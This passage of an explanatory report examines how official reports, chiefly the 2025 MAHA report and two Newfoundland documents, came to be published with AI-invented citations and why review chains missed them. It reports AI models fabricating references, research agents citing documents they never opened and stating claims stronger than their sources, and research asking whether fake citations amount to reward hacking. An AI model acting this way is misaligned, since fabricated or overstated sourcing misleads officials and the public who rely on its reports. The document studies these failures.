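# Official reports published with AI-invented references, and how reviewers missed them

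## How an official report is approved and how invented references enter it

Governments publish reports to describe a problem or argue for a policy, and the reports cite studies, statistics and laws so that readers can trace claims to their sources. Since 2025, several governments and consultancies working for them have published documents that cite studies, books or quotations nobody can find, and an AI tool was the admitted or likely source. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five government cases. An early American example is the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report on children's health, which the White House issued in May 2025.

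The invented references come from large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that are trained on very large amounts of text and write new text in reply to a request. Such a reference is published only if a model produces it and everyone who handles the document before publication leaves it in.

### The review chain

The people who handle an official document from first draft to publication make up its review chain. Each stage ends in a sign-off, where a named person or body approves the document for the next stage or for release. Chains differ between countries and kinds of document, but in a common one, an official or a hired consultant writes the draft and their supervisor reads it. In a consultancy, a partner, one of the firm's senior owners, is usually responsible for it to the client. The department that commissioned the work comments on the draft and accepts it. Other departments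 can then object before the minister approves it, and major policy also needs the cabinet's approval. A communications team prepares the published version.

The *Cabinet Handbook* from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes how submissions reach the federal cabinet. Departments help their ministers draft submissions, and may not circulate an "Exposure Draft" to other departments until the minister approves it. Under the department's timetable, that draft goes out ten days before the cabinet meets, and other departments comment on its errors, impacts, risks and challenges. Five days before the meeting, they comment formally on a near-final version, while the Cabinet Division, which runs the process, completes a compliance check. Ministers receive the final text, including the comments, three days before the meeting. Tasmania's *Cabinet Handbook* (2026) divides the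 work in a similar way. The premier's department and the Treasury write whole-of-government advice, and other affected agencies comment on their own portfolios.

Each of these approvals covers a different aspect of the report. A supervisor confirms that the draft answers the brief, and a partner that the firm can stand behind it. Lawyers check legality, the treasury checks cost, and other departments check whether the text conflicts with their own programmes. The minister takes responsibility for the policy position, and communications staff check the tone. None of these approvals requires anyone to look up the cited sources. A department that comments on "errors" could report a false reference, but it has only days to respond and good reason to spend them on the passages that affect its own work. Often the drafter is the only person whose job includes looking at the sources, and each later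 reader can easily assume that someone earlier has checked them.

Some bodies do assign someone to check a report against its evidence. At the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the team behind a report must link every sentence to the evidence for it, which GAO (2019) calls indexing. An analyst who had no part in the report then goes through the links and passes or fails each sentence. According to another GAO account, this check comes last, after all the internal reviews. The check takes up a second analyst's time on every report. Because an audit office's whole product is evidence, it has more reason to accept that than a policy department does.

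### Four faults

A reference can fail in several ways, and a check that exposes one fault will miss another. Suppose that a government is writing a report on school breakfasts and that one relevant study exists: Okafor and Lind, "Breakfast Clubs in Rural Schools", *Journal of School Meals*, 2014, which found slightly better attendance among younger pupils. (The study, its authors and the journal are fictional.)

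| Fault | What it is | Made-up example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A citation to a work that does not exist | Okafor and Lind, "Free Breakfast and Attendance: A National Trial", 2019. Nobody ran such a trial or wrote such an article. |
| Misattributed reference | A citation that joins real authors or titles to the wrong work, journal or year | "Breakfast Clubs in Rural Schools", credited to Okafor and Brandt, *Education Today*, 2016 |
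| Unsupporting reference | A citation to a real work that does not back the claim attached to it | The correct 2014 reference, placed behind the sentence "Free breakfasts raise exam results" |
| Invented quotation | Words in quotation marks that the named source does not contain | "No attendance policy is cheaper than breakfast" (Okafor and Lind 2014, p. 12). Page 12 has no such sentence. |

An existence check means looking up whether a cited work exists as described. It catches invented and misattributed references, but not invented quotations or references that do not support the claim. Catching those requires a support check, in which someone reads the cited work and compares it with what the report says.

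People made mistakes in references long before chatbots. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that such errors are common even in peer-reviewed journals, so a wrong year or a poorly chosen source is weak evidence of how a text was written. An invented article is much harder to explain as a careless mistake.

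Invention and misattribution often overlap. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations that got past reviewers at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. One is a clear invention, citing an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal, in a volume that contains no such article. But models often combine real details. In the tests by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a published heart study with a database number that belongs to a paper on orthodontics. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking software, sorts 14 kinds of false reference by how much work it takes to expose them. Some include a working DOI, the permanent identifier of an article, so a checker who only follows the DOI will pass them.

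Researchers also define hallucinated citations differently. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated when no authoritative record matches all its essential details, which includes many misattributed references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the same work. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates for similar output.

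### How a model comes to produce a false reference

In pretraining, the first phase of a model's training, developers fit the model to a huge body of text so that it gives high probability to similar text. The form of a reference is easy to learn because surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages appear in much the same order in countless examples. The vocabulary of titles within a field is also fairly predictable. But which authors and page numbers belong to a particular title is an arbitrary fact that the model can't infer from these patterns. If it hasn't retained that fact from training, it can still use the patterns to produce a reference that looks right.

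Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to such errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compared generating a true statement with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid, and derived a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of statements that the model misclassifies when researchers use it to sort a test set of half valid statements and half random false ones. V and E are the numbers of valid statements and plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is tiny, and if the model sorts little better than chance, the error rate must be high. According to the theory, a freshly pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts without a pattern is at least the share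 of those facts that occur only once in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues mostly use birthdays as their example, but language models should do no better with references, since each real reference has a vast number of plausible false versions. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is close to asking for a citation, and all three gave a wrong title. Models do seem to make more errors about rarely mentioned work. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 1 of 35 references in a general review of major depression and 10 of 31 in a general review of body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature.

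A model could still reply that it has no source. Post-training, the later phase in which developers tune a model to give useful answers, should encourage that reply. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often discourages it, because most of the tests developers use to compare their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". Guessing on these tests can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

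"Add references" is an ordinary thing for an official to type, but it makes post-trained models of the kind Naboulsi tested more likely to invent citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions in law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, three of which had only been through pretraining. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in the post-trained versions and lowered it in the other three, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Overall, the rate rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Naboulsi suspected that training rewards text for looking well sourced, and a simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time. The verdict was still "possibly, but not proven", because the models could produce the same result simply by following the request.

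AI models mostly invent new references rather than repeat earlier inventions. Topaz and colleagues gave their models 50 passages that had been published in journals with an invented reference, with that reference removed. When the models invented a reference to fill the gap, they hardly ever repeated the original one. A search for earlier uses of a suspicious title may therefore find nothing.

Researchers disagree about how far hallucination can be cured. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof has little bearing on reference lists, because ordinary software can fetch the correct record from a library database, so the model doesn't have to generate any of it.

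### How often current models get references wrong

Systematic counting began in 2023, when Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Models without web search still often invent references. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was not in any of four bibliographic indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it gave no reference in about half of its responses; 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses. Even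 when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was wrong about half the time, typically with a real first author but false co-authors.

Web search prevents most invented references in the strongest products. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven research agents, systems that search in many steps and then write a report, find papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of its 60 references and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. That test covered one narrow topic, and other tests had worse results. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the default version invented 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, or 7.13%,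 and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses in the output of ten somewhat older systems had probably never existed. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 14% to 95% of citations were invalid across 13 models and that search gave no consistent benefit. The figures for older models are a better guide to a document drafted in 2025.

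Web search does much less to ensure that a cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, all at the consultancy PwC in the United States, tested 14 models with web search on research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A language model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures, so these figures may somewhat understate support. When the researchers raised the number of search steps from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17%.

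One reason may be that the systems cite pages they never open. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from short extracts from search results. In every system's reports, at least 22% of the main claims were materially stronger than the cited evidence, and about half were for Claude Opus 5.5. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the full documents and told it to keep its claims in proportion to them, its share of such claims fell from 61% to 25%.

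A correct claim can also have an invalid reference. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that the validity of a citation did not depend on whether the answer was right. An expert in another department who recognises a claim as true therefore still doesn't know whether its reference is valid.

### Points of entry

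When a model drafts the text itself, it writes the claim and the reference together, and all four faults can occur. Perhaps nobody in the office has read the source or had a reason to.

Asking a model to find a source for a claim already written has its own risk, though it looks safer because a person wrote the claim. Topaz and colleagues set this task, with the results given above. The claim may rest on experience or a political commitment, and there may be no study of it. In that case, any reference the model supplies is either invented or does not support the claim, and the only correct response is to supply none.

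AI models can introduce errors when they complete or format a reference list, a task that seems clerical but matters in the case of Deloitte Australia. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for full entries in a standard format. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Some errors affected a single detail, while in other entries the author, title and journal were all wrong, so the model had returned a reference to something else. When software fetched the published record and a model revised its entry against it, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

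When a model reformats a complete reference list, it has fewer details to fill in and should make errors less often. But it still generates every entry anew, and a drafter may not reread the list if it looks tidy. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checks. A drafter's or contractor's disclosure that they used AI for formatting therefore doesn't rule out invented references.

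Summarising a source tends to produce unsupporting references, in which the work is real but the summary misrepresents it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three multi-step research systems. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 62% for a component that summarised several search results together. Those figures include missing citations as well as false statements. Invented quotations can also enter at this stage, when someone asks for a telling line from a long document. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch treat invented quotations as a separate fault and did not count them.

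A department that reuses an earlier strategy or a consultant's draft also inherits its references, which look as if someone has already checked them. The evidence on what a model adds at this stage is indirect. In one of the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the component that assembled it from the others' notes, which suggests that merging texts is risky even when the parts are sound. Translation can also make a real reference look invented. If a model translates the French title of a real article into English, the article may not appear in any catalogue under that name, and an outside reader who checks the report after publication and had no part in approving it can easily conclude that the article doesn't exist.

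## The MAHA report: what the published text shows

Nearly all the evidence about the MAHA report comes from its published text. Archived copies preserve the first version, and reporters compared it with the later ones within hours. Officials told reporters almost nothing about how the MAHA commission had worked.

### The commission and its deadline

President Donald Trump created the "Make America Healthy Again" commission on 13 February 2025 by executive order, *Establishing the President's Make America Healthy Again Commission* (2025). He gave it 100 days to submit an assessment of chronic disease in children and 180 days to submit a strategy based on it. The order called for "rigorous and transparent data" and for "increasing methodological rigor" in science. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health and Human Services, chaired the commission, and Vincent Haley, Trump's assistant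 for domestic policy, was its executive director. The other members were cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies and White House offices, who could each send someone in their place. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, noted that only two of the 14 members were doctors.

The commission released its assessment, *The MAHA Report* (2025), on 22 May. The health department (HHS) noted in its press release, *MAHA Commission Unveils Landmark Report Exposing Root Causes of Childhood Chronic Disease* (2025), that this was 98 days after the order. Kennedy presented the report at the White House the same day, according to Lee (2025) in *MAHA Report's Fake Citations A Red Flag For Experts*. Fortune reported that he called it a "milestone" full of "gold standard" science. In the report itself, the commission used "gold standard" mainly for research it wanted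 others to do. It promised "radical transparency" and "a clear, evidence-based foundation" for policy in its own work, but described peer review at medical journals as "ineffective and biased".

Kennedy refused to give details of who wrote the report, according to TribLive. East Carolina University's library catalogues the *Make our children healthy again assessment* (2025) with "United States" as its author. Trump's order establishes one step in the review chain. The commission had to submit the assessment through Kennedy and Haley, which gave both of them a formal sign-off, though this doesn't show whether either of them read the footnotes.

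Some of the footnotes suggest how late the work ran. Several give dates between 14 and 16 May for looking up a web page, six to eight days before the release. If those dates are right, people were still adding sources at a point when, on the Australian cabinet's timetable, other departments would already have had the draft. Another footnote, for a survey of children's health, gives a date in February 2021. The commission didn't exist then, so somebody probably copied that reference from an older document. (The archived copies have a "draft" stamp on the list of members and may differ in places from the file that the White House first posted, but they contain the faulty references that reporters described.)

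### Checking 522 footnotes

Emily Kennard and Margaret Manto of NOTUS, a nonprofit American news outlet, were the first to publish a check of the references. NOTUS spent five days checking the 522 footnotes, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, which NOTUS published on the morning of 29 May, a week after the release, reported that seven of the cited sources did not seem to exist.

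To check whether a paper existed, Kennard and Manto searched for its title, followed the DOI, looked through the contents of the journal issue and asked the supposed author. Two of the seven citations were to studies of drug advertising, one credited to Robert Findling and the other to an "M. B. Shah". Neither study was in the journal named in the footnote. Findling is a real psychiatrist, and his university confirmed that he never wrote such an article. Kennard and Manto found no ADHD researcher named M. B. Shah with a Google Scholar profile.

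These two invented studies were more serious than a false citation for a well-known fact, because the commission described results that did not exist. It presented the studies as "broadly illustrative" of the harm that advertising does, and said they showed that advertisements with vague lists of symptoms had led parents to ask for drugs their children did not need.

Other reporters counted differently. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, counted four nonexistent papers and three misrepresented ones. This count may come from the NOTUS article, which describes four invented papers and three misread ones as examples. In a later article, though, NOTUS confirmed that all seven were nonexistent. The New York Times then found two more, according to Dyer, so the total was probably at least nine.

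Seven of the 522 references in the MAHA Commission's report were false, or 1.3%, and a spot check can easily miss all of them. An expert whose annotated copy of the report is on a University of California, San Francisco website spot-checked references in the opening pages and the chapter on chemicals, and judged them "generally correct". That may well be true of those pages, since the four invented papers that NOTUS named are all cited in later chapters.

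Kennard and Manto also checked whether sources supported the claims that cited them, mostly by asking the researchers. The commission had cited a review as evidence that psychotherapy works at least as well as drugs. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician who worked on the review, told NOTUS that her team had compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo and had not included psychotherapy. Yet 39 pages later the commission cited the same review for the small effect of antidepressants, which the team did measure. Reviewers therefore need to compare a source with each claim that cites it, even if they have already approved it for another claim. Another researcher, Mariana Figueiro, found that the commission had cited her study of college students for a claim about children and had named the wrong journal.

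The Washington Post published its own check the same day, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. It found that at least 37 footnotes appeared more than once and at least 21 links were dead. Repeated footnotes are weak evidence of AI use, though the Post treated them as typical of chatbots. A report that gives the full reference in every footnote will repeat any source it cites more than once.

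Anyone who read the MAHA Commission's report in full could have noticed some errors without looking anything up, because details of the same work or claim differ from one place to another. Two footnotes cite a U.S. News & World Report article on school recess under different authors, and the Post found that neither had written it. Two consecutive footnotes give the same title, journal and year for a study of recess, but different authors and page numbers. The report also says that antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800%, but page 17 dates the rise from 1993 to 2009 and page 54 from 1995 to 2009. Both footnotes for that claim cite an article whose title covers 1995 to 2008.

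At least one fault probably came from editing rather than AI. The commission wrote that American children receive ADHD drugs 19 times as often as Japanese children, and noted in a footnote that it had calculated this from "references 391, 399, and 400". Those references are an essay on government pressure on social media companies and two papers on the benefits of nature. The numbering probably shifted when someone added footnotes, and nobody updated the cross-reference.

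### The anxiety paper

Footnote 370 credits an article on adolescents' mental health during the pandemic to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes and two co-authors. The commission cited it to support the statement that 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% symptoms of depression, with higher rates among girls.

Almost every detail of the reference is plausible. Keyes studies mental health, *JAMA Pediatrics* is a real journal, and the cited pages, 1226 to 1234, fall within the cited issue, which runs from page 1160 to 1276. But Tuquero looked up the volume and issue and found an article with a different title by other people. The DOI looks realistic but leads to an error page.

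Keyes told NOTUS that the cited article "is not a real paper that I or my colleagues were involved with". She said her group had researched the topic but had not published an article with that title or those co-authors in that journal. Her answer matters because a search can miss a real article for trivial reasons. NOTUS printed "abuse" instead of "use" in the title, so an exact search for its version could have missed the article even if it existed.

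The White House replaced the reference with a 2024 brief from KFF, a health policy organisation. According to KFF, 21% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety and 17% had symptoms of depression in 2021 and 2022. Both figures fall within the commission's ranges, so the claim was about right although its source did not exist. The first version of the report already cited the KFF brief in footnote 402, four pages after it cited the invented article.

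### The asthma claim

In a passage on asthma drugs, the commission wrote that "an estimated 25-40% of mild cases are overprescribed". Footnote 420 cites "Overprescribing of Oral Corticosteroids for Children With Asthma", listed as a 2017 article in *Pediatrics* by Harold Farber and three co-authors. Farber, a specialist in children's lung diseases, told NOTUS that he had not written it and had never worked with the other people listed. When Kennard and Manto searched Google for the exact title, the only result was the MAHA report.

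However, Farber had published a similar article in *Pediatrics* in 2017 with different co-authors. It covered one Texas plan in Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) between 2011 and 2015. The reference matches the first author, journal and year of this real article but not its title or co-authors, so it falls between invention and misattribution. NOTUS counted it as nonexistent, which seems fair, since no work has that title.

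The corrected sentence no longer includes percentages. It reads "There is evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids for mild cases of asthma", and its footnote cites Farber's real article. This claim is much weaker than the first version, which gave a rate and seemed to cover asthma drugs in general rather than one type.

Farber still objected after the correction, telling NOTUS that doctors prescribe too little asthma medicine as well as too much. He had earlier warned that applying his results to the whole country would take "a tremendous leap of faith". The American College of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology (ACAAI) argued that the best evidence points to underprescribing. HHS later defended the passage as encouragement for "evidence-based prescribing", according to The Lund Report.

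### New references and new errors

The White House had begun to correct the report before NOTUS published anything. NOTUS compared versions of the report and found that five footnotes in the one from 27 May included notes about repairs to links and authors' names. That version's file name contained dates from 24 to 27 May and the initials "DPC". The initials probably stand for the Domestic Policy Council, which Haley led, so his staff may have worked on the corrections. All seven invented references remained after these corrections. The link for one of them, the Keyes article, did not work, so whoever repaired the links either did not try them all or did not ask why that one failed.

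Most of the known changes came on 29 May. Copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, show that a batch of them was made between 10:15 a.m. and 3:28 p.m. The White House also deleted its earlier notes about corrections and stopped marking new ones, so readers that evening could not tell what had changed. In total, the White House edited or replaced at least 18 references. It replaced five of the invented ones with completely different works and two with real studies by the same authors, according to Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*.

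Where a real study by the same author replaced an invented one, the original reference may have been a garbled citation of the real study. The other five replacements are harder to explain this way. Somebody had to find new evidence for a claim the government had already published, then either keep the claim or adjust it to fit the new evidence.

The White House also changed references that were real but did not support their claims, and several of the new ones had the same fault:

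| Claim | First reference | Replacement | Does the replacement support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising of antidepressants leads parents to make inappropriate requests for teenagers | Invented article credited to Findling | A 2006 study of prescriptions from 1994 to 2001 | Only after rewording: advertising "is believed to encourage" greater use |
| Psychotherapy works at least as well as drugs | Real review that did not cover psychotherapy | An overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers | No. It covers adults, and the passage is about children |
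| Recess and physical education have declined since the 1970s | Real title credited to the wrong authors | A real study by those authors | No. It compares the behaviour of 8- and 9-year-olds with and without daily recess |
| Screens in bedrooms delay children's melatonin | Real study of room lighting in adults | "Digital media and sleep in childhood and adolescence" | It is at least about the right age group and the right source of light |

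Cuijpers told NOTUS that results for adults do not carry over to adolescents. He added that the commission had left out his finding that therapy and drugs together work better than either alone. When Dyer tried the new link to Cuijpers's overview on 4 June, it led to an error page. The recess footnote was also corrected. The new version paired the right authors with the right title, so it would pass a check that the article exists, but the article does not deal with trends over time.

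The people making these changes were working within hours of a public embarrassment, and they seem to have looked for articles on the right topic without reading them. When people under time pressure check only that a reference exists, they can replace an invented reference with a real one that doesn't support the claim, which is harder for the next reader to detect.

### "Formatting issues"

On 29 May, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt acknowledged "some formatting issues" but said these did "not negate the substance of the report", as Dolby reported in *The White House Blames 'Formatting Issues' for the MAHA Report's Citation Problems*. HHS said in a statement that it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the substance "remains the same".

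The report had dozens of errors that could fairly be called formatting, such as broken links and misnumbered issues, but citing an article that nobody wrote isn't a formatting error. According to Dyer, Xavier Becerra, Kennedy's predecessor as health secretary, rejected the formatting explanation and said that publishers should check such things before they publish.

The White House was right that the substance remained the same if "substance" means the four causes the commission blamed for childhood disease: poor diet, chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medicine. The corrections left all four in place. None of them rested on the seven footnotes, and some of the commission's priorities have good evidence from elsewhere. University of Pennsylvania researchers who reviewed the science found several priorities worth supporting, as Medscape reported in *New Report Breaks Down Science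 Behind MAHA*.

But the report also makes specific claims, and some of those changed. The estimate for asthma overprescription disappeared, and that percentage was what mattered to a doctor or legislator who wanted to know how often children receive asthma drugs they don't need. A claim about advertising, first presented as a finding, was later presented as a belief. The anxiety figures remained, with a proper source, so the official reply is accurate for that claim and wrong for the other two.

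Jolie Apicella, a healthcare lawyer, told Lee that the authors seemed to have reached their conclusions first and looked for support afterwards. The corrections are consistent with this, since the White House mostly kept its claims and replaced the evidence. But they don't prove it, because a drafter could also have known a true fact and used a chatbot to supply a reference for it. Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association thought that the false references made the whole report useless for policymaking. His point was that readers could no longer assume that anyone had checked the rest, though false references don't make every claim in the report false.

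The Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen condemned the apparent use of AI, according to the Post. The commission went ahead with its second document, a strategy that Trump's order required it to base on the assessment. Kennedy announced the strategy at a news conference later in the year, according to the Star Tribune's *What's in the White House's 'Make Our Children Healthy Again' report*.

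### Traces of ChatGPT

The best evidence that someone used AI is the word "oaicite" in some of the web addresses. In the second footnote of the MAHA Commission's report, "contentReference", "oaicite" and a number are attached to the end of the DOI for a publication by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. ChatGPT users have reported the same marker in their output, according to Tuquero. It looks like an internal placeholder that the program should have turned into a clickable source, and a person typing a reference would have no reason to write it. The Post found another marker in a footnote for an article on baby formula.

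The marker is close to definitive evidence that the text of those footnotes passed through ChatGPT. Dyer went further, calling it a "definitive indication" that someone had gathered the research with the chatbot, but the marker would look the same if the drafter had instead asked ChatGPT to write a passage or tidy a list that a person had compiled.

The marker also does not show where the invented references came from. The Commonwealth Fund publication is real, and none of the four invented references that NOTUS named has a marker in the archived copy. We can only infer that a chatbot produced them, though the inference is strong. They combine real researchers and journals with false titles, as models often do. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Lee that he had seen plenty of false information in government reports but never fake citations. A person could also have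 invented the Keyes article, but would have had little reason to, because the report already contained a real source for the same figures.

Two other footnotes contain fragments of Markdown, a simple text-formatting code that chatbots use for links. Many other programs use it too, so the fragments are only weak additional evidence of AI use.

The White House removed one "oaicite" marker in the early afternoon of 29 May and the one on the baby formula article that evening, according to the Post. Deleting a marker doesn't require anyone to check the source it was attached to, and readers who have only the corrected file can no longer see that trace of ChatGPT.

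Dolby reported that when NOTUS asked whether AI had played a part in writing the report, Leavitt replied "I can't speak to that" and referred the question to HHS. HHS had not answered when that article appeared. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the department, later sent Lee a statement but did not answer questions about AI or the missing correction notes. In these exchanges, nobody confirmed or denied that AI had been used, or said what it might have been used for.

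### Reviewers the text cannot identify

The published text also can't show who reviewed the report or what they looked for. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn scientific papers, told Lee that either people "who didn't know what they were doing" had checked the report or nobody had.

A third possibility is that competent people read the report closely, but for something other than its sources. That would fit the way departments usually approve documents. According to a Politico article summarised by KFF Health News, food, farming and drug companies had lobbied Kennedy to soften the language, and the published report was milder than his earlier statements. The chapter on chemicals says that farmers rely on pesticides and warns that "precipitous changes" could harm the food supply. The annotator of the San Francisco copy attributed some of the report's pro-industry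 wording to political interference. If so, somebody with influence read those pages carefully. But the annotator was interpreting the wording, and the drafters may have chosen it themselves.

Any attentive reader should have noticed one error. The commission blamed the experts behind the fifth edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-5) for loosening the criteria for ADHD and bipolar disorder, and so "driving a 40-fold increase in diagnoses in children 1994-2003", but that edition came out in 2013. Dyer found the sentence still in the report on 4 June, six days after the White House began replacing the invented references.

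## Newfoundland, ENISA and KPMG: footnotes counted by outside readers

NOTUS found the invented references in the MAHA report by checking its footnotes one by one. Outside readers did similar checks on two reports for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, two from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and a study of AI by the consultancy KPMG. The main evidence in these cases is the readers' counts and the issuers' replies. The counts depend on what each reader treated as a fault and how many references they checked.

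### The Education Accord

Newfoundland and Labrador's Liberal government released the Education Accord in August 2025 as a ten-year plan for the province's schools, colleges and universities. Karen Goodnough and Anne Burke, education professors at Memorial University, had chaired the work for 18 months. The report was 418 pages long and cost about C$755,000, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*.

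In September, the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 citations in the accord were to journal articles and documents that did not exist. Price (2025), in *Canada*, reprinted the opening of the CBC story, which mentions a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly made by Canada's National Film Board. The film doesn't exist. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) explained that the University of Victoria's style guide uses it as a made-up example of how to format a citation. A chatbot could have picked up the example from its training text, but a person could also have pasted it into the reference list as a template and forgotten to delete it, so the film alone does not prove AI use.

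Bernard Davis, then the education minister, answered that 15 false sources out of 450, or about 3%, did not harm the report's credibility. That percentage is a poor measure of credibility, because the harm depends on which claims the 15 sources supported. It does help explain how reviewers could have missed the false sources. Someone who looked up ten references at random would have had a 29% chance of finding at least one of the 15, and would have had to look up about 20 for an even chance.

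Davis also denied that anyone had used AI to create the accord, calling the idea "preposterous", according to The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. He was rejecting the idea that AI had generated the whole document, but drafters can write 400 pages themselves and still ask a chatbot to complete the reference list.

It is still unclear who added the false references. Goodnough and Burke told CBC that they did not know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government". The Progressive Conservatives took office in October, and in November their education department described the references as "generated by AI" and promised strict review of any AI use "within government". The Independent read this as a hint that the errors arose in government. The department's statement is weaker evidence than an admission,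 because the new ministers had a political reason to blame their predecessors. The co-chairs also had a professional reason to attribute the errors to someone else. Comparing the co-chairs' last draft with the published file could settle the question.

If the co-chairs are right, the false references were added to the report after the people who knew its sources had finished working on it. Even a perfect check of their draft would not have caught them, so the check needed to come last, as it does at the GAO.

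The province took the accord off its website and hired Brack and Brine, a research and editing firm in Labrador, to check every reference. In October the department expected a corrected version within weeks, but later postponed it to the new year.

### The health workforce plan

The second Newfoundland report was already public when CBC exposed the first. In March 2023 the province hired Deloitte to plan its health workforce. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) valued the contract at $1.1 million. The province ended up paying just under $1.6 million in eight instalments, according to Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025). The health department published the 526-page plan on 29 May 2025. It forecasts the need for workers in 21 health occupations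 over ten years and makes more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

The Independent, a news outlet that covers the province, reported on 22 November 2025 that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist or appeared not to. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* gives evidence for three of them, including an article on the cost-effectiveness of a programme to retain rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor listed as a co-author, said her team had never done such an analysis, "nor did we ever have the financial data to do it". Gail Tomblin Murphy, a researcher at Dalhousie University, said that an article on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment "does not exist" and that she had worked with only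 three of her six supposed co-authors.

The evidence on the third article was weaker at first. Deloitte had cited the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy* for a study of stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic, but the link in the footnote led to an article on something else. The Independent could not find the study in academic search engines or on the journal's site, and reported only that it could not confirm that the study existed. Days later, the society that owns the journal confirmed that it had never published such an article.

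Deloitte replied that it stood by its recommendations and would make "a small number of citation corrections, which do not impact the report findings". That is plausible for the claim about respiratory therapists, since few people would doubt that the pandemic increased their workload. The other two references supported the claims that incentives to stay cost less than replacing staff and that hiring locally is usually cheapest. A health department could base its spending on these claims, and MacLeod's answer suggests there may be no data to support the first one for rural nurses. The findings are supported only if Deloitte has other evidence for them.

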